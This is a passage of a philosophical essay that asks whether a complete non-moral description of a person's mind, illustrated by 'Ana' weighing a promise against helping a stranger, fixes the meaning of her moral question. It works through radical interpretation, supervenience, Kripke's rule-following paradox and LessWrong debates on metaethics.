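# Whether a Complete Description of a Human Mind Fixes What Moral Questions Mean

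## The question and the distinctions it depends on

A moral question, such as whether it is right to break a promise, can have a correct answer only if the words in it mean something. Where that meaning comes from is a question for the philosophy of language, which studies how words come to stand for things, and for metaethics, which studies what moral words and judgments are about. The question becomes sharper if we suppose that somebody has a complete description of one person's mind, covering everything about its workings in non-moral terms and in enough detail to run as a program. Would the description settle what the person is asking when they ask what is right, or would a human being still have to interpret it?

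Suppose Ana has promised to meet a friend, and on the way she comes across a stranger in trouble. She asks herself, "Is it right to break my promise in order to help a stranger?" A team of researchers has a complete description of Ana's mind and can run it as often as they like.

The problem is older than the idea of running a mind on a computer. In the second half of the twentieth century, W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett argued over how far an outsider's evidence could settle what a speaker means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* follows that debate from Quine's claim that no way of assigning meanings and beliefs to a speaker is uniquely correct. Between 2008 and 2011, people on and around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, returned to the problem by asking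 whether one could derive morality from human brains. Some had a practical motive, since a machine built to act well would have to get its standards from somewhere. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, proposed asking first how a brain comes to label things "right". He granted that this "is not the same question" as what is right, because it belongs to cognitive science, but he hoped that answering it would make the moral question easier to ask.

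### Four things to want from the description

A prediction of what Ana will say is the easiest result to get. The researchers enter the scene in front of her, run the program and write down the output, "Yes, I should stop and help." Researchers who knew no English could transcribe the sounds and be right every time, because the prediction doesn't require knowing what the words mean.

What Ana says does not settle what she believes, since she might say yes because somebody is listening. Even when she is sincere, there are two ways to report her belief. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis 1974) illustrates them with a man called Karl, about whom an investigator knows every physical fact and nothing else. The investigator wants to know whether Karl could use the sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay" to express something he believes, and also whether Karl believes that snow is white. These are separate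 pieces of information until someone finds out what Karl's sentences mean. Similarly, the researchers might establish that Ana accepts the sentence "It is right to stop" without knowing what she believes when she accepts it.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?* said that what humans believe about right and wrong is a question for psychology, and how brains represent those beliefs is a question for neuroscience. The commenter saw no role for philosophy in either. This division works reasonably well once the psychologist knows which of Ana's states are beliefs about right and wrong. But to know that, the psychologist already needs some view of what her states are about.

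The meaning, or content, of Ana's question is what would make an answer to it correct. A question can have content before the person asking it has any belief on the subject, and Ana is asking because she has not made up her mind. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question meaning = resolution conditions*, describes a family of theories on which the meaning of a question is the set of propositions that count as answers to it. For Ana's question the set has two members: that breaking the promise is right, and that it is not. Which propositions these are depends on the meaning of "right". If it means whatever produces the most well-being, answering yes makes a claim about well-being. If it means whatever Ana's community permits, answering yes makes a claim about her community, which a survey could refute. The rule or fact that separates correct answers from incorrect ones is the question's standard of correctness,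 and nearly all the difficulty of finding it in Ana's case comes from having to settle what "right" means.

Ana does not seem to be asking what she herself thinks, which the researchers could look up. If she were, any view she settled on would be correct simply because she had settled on it, and people who agonise over a promise do not seem to want that. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, made a similar point about mathematics in the discussion under Sawin's *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011). Dai argued that calling a mathematical statement true does not mean that one thinks it true, or that one would think so if one were smarter. Dai was less sure that the comparison applied to morality, and allowed that some uses of "ought" might not mean anything.

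Finally, someone might want to know the answer, which is whether breaking this promise is right. Lewis's diagram of his problem has boxes for Karl's physical make-up, his beliefs and desires, and the meanings of his sentences, but no box for whether the things Karl thinks good are good. People can understand a question without knowing its answer, as with the question of exactly how many people were alive on the first day of the year 1000. Even if the researchers knew the standard of correctness, to answer the question they would still need to know things about the friend and the stranger that are not in Ana's mind.

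### Levels of description

The researchers could write their description at a physical level, in terms of neurons, chemicals and charges. Lewis defines the physical facts about Karl, which he labels P, broadly enough to include every particle and field in Karl's body, Karl's whole physical history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. The researchers could also write at a computational level, describing a set of internal states and the rules that take the system from each state to the next, but leaving out what the system is made of. Or they could write at a psychological level, saying that Ana remembers promising, fears letting her friend down, and wants the stranger to be safe.

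The neuroscientist David Marr divided the levels differently, in a scheme that *Supervenience* (Bennett 2025) describes as perhaps the best known of its kind in cognitive science. His implementational level describes the hardware, his algorithmic level describes the procedure, and his computational level describes what the system computes and why. A runnable program of Ana's mind therefore belongs to the algorithmic level, even though the name "computational" might suggest otherwise.

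The choice of level matters because descriptions at some levels already include an interpretation. Someone who writes "this circuit works out which action is right" has said what the circuit is for, and someone who writes "Ana believes that promises bind" has given a belief its content. If the complete description may include sentences like these, it settles what Ana means only because its author has already put the meaning in. In the hard case, the researchers have everything at the physical level and the level of the program, but must work out the interpretation themselves.

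The phrase "in non-moral terms" also needs clarifying, because some philosophers think that goodness and pleasantness are the same property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* notes that, on this view, pleasantness is a moral property. A record of Ana's pleasures would then break the rule against moral information. The philosopher Frank Jackson proposes sorting words instead of properties. The description may use predicates such as "is round" or "is accelerating", but not "is right" or "is good". Critics doubt that the two vocabularies can always be clearly separated, but the distinction is clear enough for Ana's case, since the researchers can at least avoid calling anything right in their own voice.

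### Fixing and deriving

Facts fix a content when they leave only one possibility for what it is. To derive a content is to work it out from the description by reasoning alone. Deriving is the stronger requirement, and much confusion comes from treating the two as the same.

Lewis explicitly asked how the facts fix what Karl means ("how do the facts determine these facts?"), not how anyone could find it out. To dramatise the question, he spoke of a "mighty knower" who reasons from all the physical facts to all the others. He also noted that physical facts could determine every fact about Karl's mind even if nobody could state the mental facts in the language of physics.

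Even in pure logic, some facts can fix another fact without entailing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) takes up an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell, which can be put in terms of a dinner party. Suppose someone establishes of each guest, by name, that he or she is vegetarian. It does not follow that all the guests are vegetarian, because the list of names does not rule out another guest. Yet the particular facts fix the general one, because two dinners that matched in every particular fact about who was there and what they ate could not differ in whether all the guests were vegetarian. Deriving the general fact requires the extra premise that there was nobody else.

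Gold is an example of the same point that depends less on logic. Anything without 79 protons in its atoms is not gold, and could not have been. But people used the word competently for thousands of years before anybody knew what a proton was, and they could not have discovered this fact about gold by reflecting on the word.

Philosophers who study meaning add to the list of physical truths the harmless premise that nothing exists beyond what those truths require. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) do this in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, then ask whether an ideally rational interpreter could deduce what a person believes, desires and means. They conclude that the existing versions of decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice on which Lewis and Davidson relied, do not allow this deduction. Their result concerns whether meanings can be derived from physical facts. A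 successful deduction would show that physical facts fix meanings, so its failure removes one argument for that view but leaves open whether the view is true.

### Supervenience and its limits

This kind of dependence is called supervenience. Moral properties supervene on non-moral ones if no two things can differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. In Bennett's example, one lie cannot be permissible and another impermissible unless something else distinguishes them, such as what the liars intended. The entry on ethics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to be right if it matches this one in the sum, the method, the trust betrayed and all the consequences. G. E. Moore stated a thesis of this form in 1922, R. M. Hare was using the word "supervenience" by 1952, and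 Davidson brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1970.

Many philosophers accept that morality supervenes on the non-moral facts. This thesis is about whether Ana's act is right, not about what her question means. Whether the act is right depends on the whole situation, so the researchers' non-moral facts about her mind are not enough to settle it. Suppose two Anas have exactly the same mind and face strangers who look the same, but one stranger is badly hurt and the other is pretending. Breaking the promise might be right for one Ana and wrong for the other. This is consistent with supervenience because the strangers differ.

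A parallel thesis concerns meaning. Lewis assumed, as a "minimal materialism", that no two Karls could be exactly alike physically and differ in what they believe, desire or mean. Even someone who grants this has to ask how much of the world must match for meanings to match. As Bennett observes, the shapes on a dollar bill depend only on the ink on the paper, but its being a dollar depends on who printed it and where. A flawless counterfeit has the same shapes but is not a dollar. Philosophers say that the shapes supervene locally and being a dollar supervenes only globally. If what Ana means by "right" is like the shapes, her mind may be enough to fix it. If it is like being a dollar, a perfect duplicate of her mind in different surroundings could be asking a different question.

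Supervenience also holds too easily to explain much. In Bennett's example, the sum of two and two supervenes on whether Sara's T-shirt is black, because the sum cannot differ at all and so cannot differ without a difference in the T-shirt. Similarly, if the basic principles of morality are necessary truths, a complete description of Ana's mind leaves only one possibility open for them, but so does a complete description of a teapot. The content of Ana's question, however, could have been different, since she might have grown up using the sound "right" for something else. The claim that her mind fixes this content is therefore substantive and could be false.

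### Three versions of the thesis

People who say that a description of a mind cannot settle what a moral question means may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The boldest view, the open-content thesis, is that the description does not fix the content at all, and that no further non-moral facts would fix it. One version applies Quine's view of translation to Ana: several incompatible readings of her question fit all the facts, and none of them is the correct one. An interpreter who picked a reading would then be making a choice that could not be right or wrong. Lewis allowed for some indeterminacy. He wrote that it begins where the physical facts stop determining what Karl means, and he expected it to be slight.

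On the missing-premise thesis, the description fixes what Ana is asking, so an interpreter can be right or wrong about it, but nobody can derive what she is asking from the description without adding premises. It is hard to decide what counts as an added premise. Lewis reasons from P to Karl's mind using general principles about persons, one of which is that the interpreter should credit Karl, as far as possible, with the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Lewis holds that these principles belong to the common-sense theory that gives "belief" and "desire" their meaning, so using them requires only knowing what the words mean. A critic could object that a principle containing "ought" is a normative assumption, meaning a premise about what is good, rational or mistaken, and that the interpreter has added it to the description.

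According to the outside-facts thesis, a description of Ana's mind alone is too narrow, because her mind fixes what she is asking only together with facts beyond it. These may be facts about the people she learned the word "right" from, or the experts and friends whose corrections she would accept. Lewis came to think he had made this kind of mistake himself. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) he called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", since it would have been the right one only if Karl were a unique being. If the thesis is true, the remedy may be a longer description that includes the people around Ana, rather than a human reader. The missing-premise thesis could also be true, since the longer description might fix what Ana is asking and still leave the researchers unable to work it out.

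## The argument that a mind alone does not pose a moral question

The researchers can put any scene in front of Ana's program and watch what it does. There is nevertheless an argument that the program, however detailed, contains too little information to pose her question, so that somebody has to read the question into it. Parts of this argument appeared around 2011 in LessWrong comments by Wei Dai, Will Sawin and Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, who disagreed with one another about a good deal. A reconstruction from their remarks has four premises and a conclusion:

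1. A question needs a standard of correctness, since otherwise no answer to it could be right or wrong.
2. A complete description of a mind specifies what the mind does with each input.
3. Many standards fit the same doings, because any output may count as a correct answer or as an error.
4. Nothing in the description marks one of these standards as the intended one.
5. So someone must supply the standard.

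The conclusion goes further than the premises. If nothing in the description picks out a standard, something else has to, but it need not be an interpreter. On the outside-facts thesis, it could be the way the people who taught Ana English already used "right". The need for an interpreter follows only if facts like these can't pick out a standard either, as the open-content thesis holds.

On a weaker reading, premise 4 amounts to the missing-premise thesis, and the interpreter would be discovering what Ana means rather than deciding it.

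### Why a question needs a standard

An example Dai gave for another purpose supports premise 1. Dai is in a restaurant, too tired to choose, and asks a companion called Bob what to order. Bob considers what he knows of Dai's tastes, calculates which dish scores highest, and says, "You should order X." Dai noticed that Bob can't mean "by my calculation, X scores highest", because that would be true even if Bob had miscalculated. He must mean that X does score highest, which his calculation could get wrong.

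Dai later gave up the idea that Bob's advice reduces to a mathematical statement about scores. Dai had confused what a listener could infer from Bob's words with what they meant. A listener can infer from "It's raining outside" that there are puddles, but the sentence doesn't mean that there are puddles. The point about error still holds. Whatever Bob was claiming, it had to be possible for him to be wrong about it, and the same is true of any answer Ana gives herself.

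Some philosophers would still object to premise 1 as stated, because they hold that moral judgments express attitudes or commitments and do not describe anything. On their view, when Ana asks what is right, she is deciding what to support. Sawin held a similar view, and thought moral statements were well defined and useful even though they don't refer to anything. Someone who agrees with him can accept premise 1 only by allowing that a standard of correctness need not be a fact that moral words refer to.

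### Correct answers and actual answers

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because the researchers can run a complete description on any scene, including those Ana will never encounter.

The description includes more than a long table of inputs and outputs. The researchers also have every state that comes between the scene and the answer and, at the physical level, whatever caused those states. Philosophers who try to derive meaning from physical facts rely on this material. They can accept premise 2 but object that it leaves out the most useful part of the description.

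Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. In a LessWrong exchange about human preferences, one commenter insisted that the correct answer to a question about what a person prefers is distinct from the answer the person actually gives. The commenter thought that the actual answers, including those the person would give in situations that never arise, are trivial in principle to define starting from physics, but that defining the correct ones is a different and much harder problem. People know they make errors, and they would not want those errors to count as correct by definition.

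The other party to the exchange asked how anyone could tell the errors from the rest. Human preferences can run in a circle, and this commenter did not find it obvious that there is a single proper way to turn a circle into a consistent ranking. Suppose Ana prefers helping the stranger to keeping her promise, keeping her promise to phoning for an ambulance and walking on, and phoning to helping in person. No ranking of the three options fits all of these preferences. If the first preference is the mistake, the correct order is promise, phone, help. If the second is the mistake, it is phone, help, promise. If the third is the mistake, it is help, promise, phone. Each ranking puts a different option first, and each implies that Ana has made exactly one error.

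The sceptical commenter then asked whether there is also an ideal market price that real trading distorts with noise, suggesting that there is no true price behind the trades. The first commenter did not know enough about markets to address the comparison, but replied that finding noise in a signal is no reason to define the signal as including the noise. That is right, but it doesn't establish that there is a signal.

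A critic of premise 3 can point out that the researchers know more about Ana than her three preferences. They can show her the circle and see which preference she gives up. If she always gives up the same one, calmly and after sleeping on it, that looks like evidence that this preference was the error. A defender of the premise will ask why her second thought should count as the correct one. Philosophers have raised the same challenge about rule-following in general.

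### No specification to check against

Dai's best-known remark on the subject answered a proposal by Luke Muehlhauser, who was writing a series on metaethics for LessWrong. Muehlhauser's post *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* begins with the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if "sound" means an experience in somebody's brain. Muehlhauser thought that many moral disputes would clear up in the same way once people stipulated what their words meant. For people who could not say what they meant by "should", he had a more ambitious plan, which he called empathic metaethics. He would trace the cognitive algorithms that produced their question, repair the question, and answer it.

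Dai asked what repairing the question could involve when there is no "design spec buried somewhere in my brain" to check the code against. When a payroll program pays everyone twice, the programmer can call this a bug because somebody has specified what the program is for. Without a specification, paying everyone twice is just what the program does. Ana's brain may well hold something like a specification, such as a memory of her mother telling her that promises matter. But that memory is also part of the code, and the researchers would have to explain why it has more authority than whatever makes Ana stop for strangers.

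Dai's other example was Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s that picked out keywords in what people typed and replied with stock phrases. Suppose an Eliza program sometimes outputs "murder is wrong". Dai was certain that nobody would get a list of truth conditions (the conditions under which the sentence is true) by examining the program's algorithms. Muehlhauser answered that he did not assume anyone could get such a list from a human being either, and regarded this as an open research question.

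The example shows that a system can produce a moral sentence even though nothing in its workings gives the sentence a meaning. It is weaker evidence about Ana, who represents murder, distinguishes murders from accidents, and revises a judgment on learning that a death was an accident. Eliza does none of this. Dai granted that people's beliefs about the world influence the moral sentences they produce, but doubted that the sentences state facts about physics or mathematics. The example also counts slightly against premise 4. We conclude that Eliza means nothing by "murder is wrong" because we know how the program works, so a description of a system's workings can sometimes rule out a reading.

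One could ask Ana what she means. Muehlhauser was willing to take a speaker's word for it, at least for some purposes. If questioning revealed that a man meant "murder is forbidden by Yahweh" when he said "murder is wrong", then his sentence was untrue, since Muehlhauser did not believe in Yahweh. Dai objected that the man had reported his theory of wrongness, not the meaning of his words. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and one of them might have announced that by "fire" he meant the release of phlogiston. In Dai's view the announcement would have been wrong. The chemist and his opponents were arguing about the same thing, fire, and a definition that made them talk past each other would have added confusion.

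If Dai is right, whatever Ana announces is one more output for the researchers to interpret. Muehlhauser did not share the intuition and asked what it could mean for two people to have the same concept of morality while disagreeing about its most fundamental properties. Dai tentatively suggested that a concept might be the same if it plays approximately the same role in each person's cognitive algorithms. But a complete description of Ana's mind includes the role a concept plays in her cognitive algorithms. If such roles settle which concept a person is using, premise 4 is hard to defend.

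### The brain as an instrument

Yudkowsky had earlier given Dai a reason to expect the information to be in the brain. He said that his morality was "only physically written down in my brain" and nowhere else in the universe, and that the same was true of everyone else's, though he did not think that things are right because his brain thinks they are. A mind that wanted to learn human morality would therefore have to get it from human brains.

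Nesov agreed that brains might contain most of the available moral information. But he treated the brain as a fallible instrument that gathers information about morality without defining it, and intuition as one more imperfect definition. He compared the brain to a calculator. Someone can learn an arithmetical fact from the display without knowing how the calculator works, and the display doesn't make the fact true. Nesov thought people could make moral observations in the same sense. Sawin disagreed, saying that people make only physical observations and infer anything moral they learn from those.

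Nesov thinks a mind can also refer to something it does not contain. He could not remember the full text of Ted Chiang's story "Understand", but he had a copy on his computer. He could copy the file, or compute a checksum from it (a short code that depends on every character), and be sure that he was dealing with exactly that text. If Ana's word "right" works like this, the researchers could search her brain for the standard of correctness and find only a pointer to it. Premise 4 would be true of her mind, and the sensible response would be to study whatever the pointer refers to, as the outside-facts thesis recommends.

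Following a pointer requires knowing that it is a pointer and how it works. "Encodings are relative to interpretations," Nesov wrote, and something has to decide that one fact encodes another. This is the most general support anyone in these exchanges gave for premise 4, and it applies well to calculators. The shape "28" on a display stands for a number because people built the machine and read it that way, and a different community could use the same shape for something else. It is much less clear that brains get their meanings from users. Ana could wonder about her promise without anyone reading her brain, and any interpreter would also have a brain, which would raise the same question.

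### Sawin on preference orders

Sawin argued more formally for a gap between facts and values. He defined a preference order as a function that takes any two states of the world and returns whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. He held that no fact alone can imply a preference order. He also distinguished two uses of "ought". A hypothetical ought, as in "if you want to catch the train, you ought to leave now", is an ordinary statement about the world. A categorical ought, which holds whatever one wants, expresses support for a preference order, and Sawin stressed that this is different from stating that somebody supports it.

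Muehlhauser found this puzzling because he thought of a preference order as a state of the brain, together with what one could extrapolate from that state. He thought the physical facts about a brain surely imply what state it is in. Sawin replied that a brain state encodes a preference order, but the order itself is an abstract object, like a number, that many different brains could encode.

Both of them can be right. The researchers might establish which preference order Ana's brain encodes, but it would not follow that this order is correct, just as finding a belief in her brain would not make the belief true. But then Sawin's claim is more about the answer to Ana's question than about what she is asking. Even if he is right that no set of facts implies that Ana ought to stop, the description might still show what her question is, namely which preference order to support. To support premise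 4, the claim would have to be that no facts imply what Ana means by "right", and Sawin's distinction between two kinds of ought does not show that.

### The reply from wakefulness

Nesov thought the claim about preference orders was trivial, because in Sawin's sense no fact can imply anything alone. A commenter called torekp described this point as "true and important". A description of torekp's brain at the level of neurons does not imply that torekp is awake without a definition of "awake" in neuronal terms, or at least some rule connecting neurons with wakefulness. Even the definition will not capture what people mean by "awake", because someone could still sensibly ask whether a brain that satisfies it is awake, and would feel that the question was open.

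According to torekp, none of this matters if the aim is a successful definition, which "only needs to get the reference correct". The reference of "awake" is the condition the word picks out, however people think of that condition. Successful reductions in science do not usually capture the meaning of the words they reduce, so torekp asked whether ethics was a special case, and if so, why.

The comparison with wakefulness is a strong reply to the argument that a description of a mind can't fix what moral questions mean because nobody can derive a moral conclusion from it alone. Nobody can derive wakefulness from a description of neurons alone either, yet people are awake whether or not anyone interprets their neurons. A description can therefore settle the matter completely even if deriving the conclusion from it requires a connecting premise.

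Dai thought ethics was different because of what people want from it. Working out which acts are moral might require only getting the reference of "moral" right. But people now do this by intuition, and Dai wanted to understand the word's meaning in order to know what doing it correctly would involve. torekp thought Dai was asking too much, and that a reduction would be good enough if it got the reference right and implied a moral theory when combined with other truths.

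Nesov answered torekp with an analogy from mathematical logic. The usual axioms for the whole numbers, written in the standard logical language, do not fully capture what mathematicians mean by "the whole numbers". They are also true of non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and they do not prove every truth about the ordinary numbers. Yet somebody who knew only the axioms, and not what they were for, could correctly deduce an enormous amount of arithmetic. With slightly weaker axioms, Nesov said, that person could deduce far less. He wanted a definition of morality that was incomplete in the same way but still good enough to generate right actions in situations that nobody can now imagine.

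So Nesov conceded to torekp that a definition need not capture the whole meaning, but he held that getting the reference right in familiar cases is not enough, because the definition must also work where people have no intuitions to check it against. Dai asked whether Nesov would really build a powerful AI with such a limited understanding of morality. Nesov replied that humans are incomplete in the same sense and cannot capture the whole problem either.

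The comparison with wakefulness has a weakness that neither Dai nor Nesov quite put into words. "Awake" is the researchers' own word, so they bring its meaning to their study of Ana's neurons. They can also test a proposed definition on people who are plainly awake or plainly asleep. "Right" is Ana's word, and they are trying to find out what she means by it. If they test a definition against the acts they consider right, they are assuming that she means what they do. If they test it against the acts she calls right, they have to decide which of her answers are mistakes. A closer parallel would be to ask what Ana means by "awake", which raises the same difficulty even though it is not a moral question.

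## Telling a mistake from a different rule

Sorting Ana's answers into correct ones and mistakes is hard partly because people disagree about morality. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke found the same difficulty with sums, which people don't disagree about. He drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, but warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of how he put it.

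### Plus and quus

Suppose Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5 if she wanted to go on using "plus" as she always has. According to the sceptic, she has always used the word for a different function, called quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines like this:

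- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 in all other cases

Every sum Ana has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because there will always be numbers larger than any she has added.

The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an answer can be correct. Ana's answer is arithmetically correct, but it correctly answers the question she was asking only if she meant addition by "plus". The sceptic disputes only this second kind of correctness. The sceptic even allows Ana a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, which puts her in the same position as the researchers with her complete description. The sceptic then asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant addition.

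Kripke thought the suggestion was wild and no doubt false, but if so, something about Ana should make it false. Her past sums don't, since they fit both functions. She may protest that she learned a general instruction, not just examples: count out a heap of marbles for each number, push the heaps together and count the result. Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made it by combining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. If Ana explains "count" with another instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret that one too. Her memory of her mother telling her that promises matter is an inner instruction of the same sort, and it doesn't include directions for applying it to strangers in trouble.

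A more promising candidate is Ana's dispositions, meaning what she would say if asked. Just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, Ana was disposed to answer 125 before anybody mentioned 68 and 57. The researchers can find out her dispositions by running the program, which gives them far more evidence than a record of her past.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems for this idea. One is that some numbers are so long that Ana would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, and then Ana's dispositions fit both functions.

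People are also disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if he means whatever function fits his dispositions, he means a peculiar function whose value for 19 and 19 is 28, and he has never made a mistake. A list of everything a person would say includes the mistakes without marking them, so it cannot define what a mistake is.

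Finally, a disposition is a fact about what Ana will say, whereas what she means by "plus" seems to settle what she should say. Kripke gave this objection the most weight, but it is the least secure of the three. Several philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi, deny that meaning something by a word puts anyone under an obligation. But they accept that a meaningful word applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others, and the problems about long numbers and about Smith depend only on that.

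### What it costs to answer the sceptic

One repair is to disregard what Ana would say when something interferes with her thinking. Jared Warren, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, counts only normal situations, in which a person is clear-headed and not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover. On his view, Ana means addition if she has a stable tendency to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of these situations. Critics reply that she might mean a function like quus and give the sum by mistake, even with a clear head. To exclude this, they argue, Warren would have to include in his definition of a normal situation that Ana means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

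This objection seems to ask too much. Warren can say that meaning addition consists in reliably giving sums with a clear head, just as fragility consists in being apt to break. Smith is a harder case for him, because Smith forgets to carry even when he is sober and rested. It may help to look at more of Smith's dispositions. If he counted out two groups of 19 marbles and got 38, he would presumably withdraw his original answer. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie each meaning to a single disposition, and that a theory based on all of a person's dispositions together can survive them.

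The very long numbers require a different idealisation. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before anyone got it there. Perhaps Ana is similarly disposed to add numbers she could never reach. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could stay the same on Alpha Centauri, but Ana might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain that size she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she is disposed to play that well now.

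Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Lewis held that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that people mean the more natural ones unless something about them indicates otherwise. He wrote that quadding "is worse by a disjunction". Nothing about Ana indicates that she intends to do something different once the numbers reach 57, so on his view she means plus. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright also pointed out that Ana knows what she means by "plus" without comparing hypotheses about her past behaviour, and it is unclear how she could know this if simplicity settles what she means.

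Preferring simpler rules creates a further problem in morality, because people's moral rules have many exceptions. One such rule is to keep promises, except those made at gunpoint. An interpreter who always chose the simplest rule would have to treat some of these exceptions as mistakes, even though the people who hold them regard them as part of morality.

Some philosophers conclude that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, one that can't be explained in more basic terms. Kripke called this reply desperate because it leaves the state mysterious. It is also a problem for anyone who hopes to learn what Ana's question means from a description of her mind, because a description of only neurons and computational states may leave out the one fact they need. Not everyone who takes this view thinks that meanings are independent of the physical facts, but Boghossian has argued that they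 must be if they are determinate.

John McDowell, who also rejects the demand for a reduction, blames the puzzle on the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can apply to anything. If every instruction needs an interpretation, the interpretation needs one too, and so on without end. Giving Ana an interpreter would not stop this regress.

Kripke's reply, on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to the community. We may say that Ana means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours in enough cases and she doesn't give bizarre ones like 5. This tells us when we are entitled to make the claim, but Kripke did not offer it as the missing fact that makes the claim true. Looking for that fact in the community raises the original problem again, because a community also has finite dispositions and shared mistakes. Wright (1984) held that appealing to a community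 can rescue a thinner notion of correct usage, but that a community does no better than a solitary speaker at securing objective meaning. Letting agreement set the standard would be an especially serious problem in ethics, because the first people to condemn a universally accepted practice would then have been mistaken.

Each of the four replies has difficulties, but the sceptic's conclusion is harder to accept. It would mean that nobody, including the sceptic, has ever meant anything, and Kripke himself called it "insane and intolerable". It would also apply to "plus" and "green" as much as to "right", so it can't show that moral questions especially need an interpreter.

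### A calculator hit by a cosmic ray

Yudkowsky used calculators to explain how a physical thing can make a mistake. Suppose two calculators work out 19 × 103. One displays 1957. The other displays 1959 because a cosmic ray struck one of its transistors. Every particle in the second calculator followed the laws of physics, and a physicist who knew about the ray could have predicted the result. So far there is no reason to call the second calculator wrong rather than just different.

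A vote among calculators gives evidence about the right answer but doesn't explain what an error is. If a hundred calculators each fail a tenth of the time, the most common answer is very probably correct, but being the most common isn't what makes it correct. Yudkowsky explained an error as a departure from the idealised calculation that somebody has in mind and expects the device to carry out. The damaged calculator has in effect answered a different question from the one its user was asking.

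A commenter called Richard asked what plays the part of the user when the calculator is a human being. If Bob and Sally disagree about what is right, they may have different questions in mind, or they may have the same question and one of them may have miscalculated. Richard wanted to know which facts decide between these possibilities. Another commenter, Psy-Kosh, suggested that a person's question is fixed by the computation their brain performs when they try to work out what to do. Richard thought this raised the same problem again, because which idealised computation a brain is performing depends on what one leaves out when idealising.

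A third commenter, jsalvati, suggested that someone who has miscalculated will change their answer when shown the error, whereas people with different standards will still disagree. This is a sensible test for Smith. But a reply pointed out that Bob might reach a different conclusion depending on which arguments he heard first, and then stick to whichever one he reached. The test would also make it impossible to be stubbornly wrong, because anyone who refused every correction would count as having followed their own standard.

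Another participant observed that anyone can check the multiplication by laying out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and counting them, whereas in morality there are only more calculators to consult. But the pebbles show only what 19 × 103 is, not that the calculator was supposed to multiply. Someone who believed it was computing another function, with the value 1959 for these inputs, could accept the pebble count and keep that belief. The lack of a similar check in morality makes Ana's question harder to answer, but it doesn't by itself make the question's content any less definite than that of a sum.

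In 2011 Dai asked what a calculator means by "2". One participant said that a "2" on the display gets its meaning from the algorithm that produces it, while a "2" typed on the keys gets its meaning from the algorithm that uses it. People who think an act is moral usually do it, so we know roughly what the mind does with moral judgments. The objection was that this leaves out whatever produces the judgments. If a hailstorm hits the keys at random, the hailstorm means nothing by "2", even if the calculator then uses the "2" correctly.

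In Ana's case, the way her mind uses a judgment might show the researchers that it is a judgment about what to do, since it makes her stop. It wouldn't show what she is judging about promises. Her judgments are more orderly than a hailstorm, because they depend on whether the stranger is hurt and what she promised. But a process that orderly can still contain mistakes, as Smith's does.

Whether a calculator has made a mistake may depend less on its users than Yudkowsky's explanation suggests. *Miscomputing Individualistically* argues that a system's own structure can account for its miscomputations, and that theories which appeal to its surroundings have trouble doing so. In the damaged calculator, all the circuits except one transistor are still laid out for multiplication, which seems a good reason to call 1959 an error even if the calculator has no owner. The reason is weaker if the fault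 was there from the start. If the factory wired every unit so that 19 × 103 came out as 1959, the wiring alone would not distinguish a badly made multiplier from a well-made device for computing something else.

Looking inside a machine also helps rule out quus. In a comment on *Can Calculators Add?* (2021), a blog post that raises the same question about brains, Alex Popescu objected that a fixed set of outputs is not the only evidence that a calculator is adding, because one could also open the case. A machine built to quadd needs some part that checks whether a number has reached 57, and an ordinary calculator has no such part. Kripke considered this reply and pointed out that real machines have finitely many parts and break down. An eight-digit calculator, for example, cannot display 99,999,999 + 1. We can tell from its circuits exactly what it will do with that sum, but not whether it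 is adding incorrectly or correctly computing a function that stops at eight digits.

### Ana when she is tired

When Ana is rested, she judges that she should stop and help the stranger. Suppose that at the end of a night shift she looks at the same scene and judges that she should keep walking, because she promised. Three rules fit these two answers:

- One should help a stranger in trouble even if it means breaking a promise. Her tired answers are mistakes.
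- One should help unless one is exhausted. She makes no mistakes.
- One should keep one's promise. Her rested answers are mistakes.

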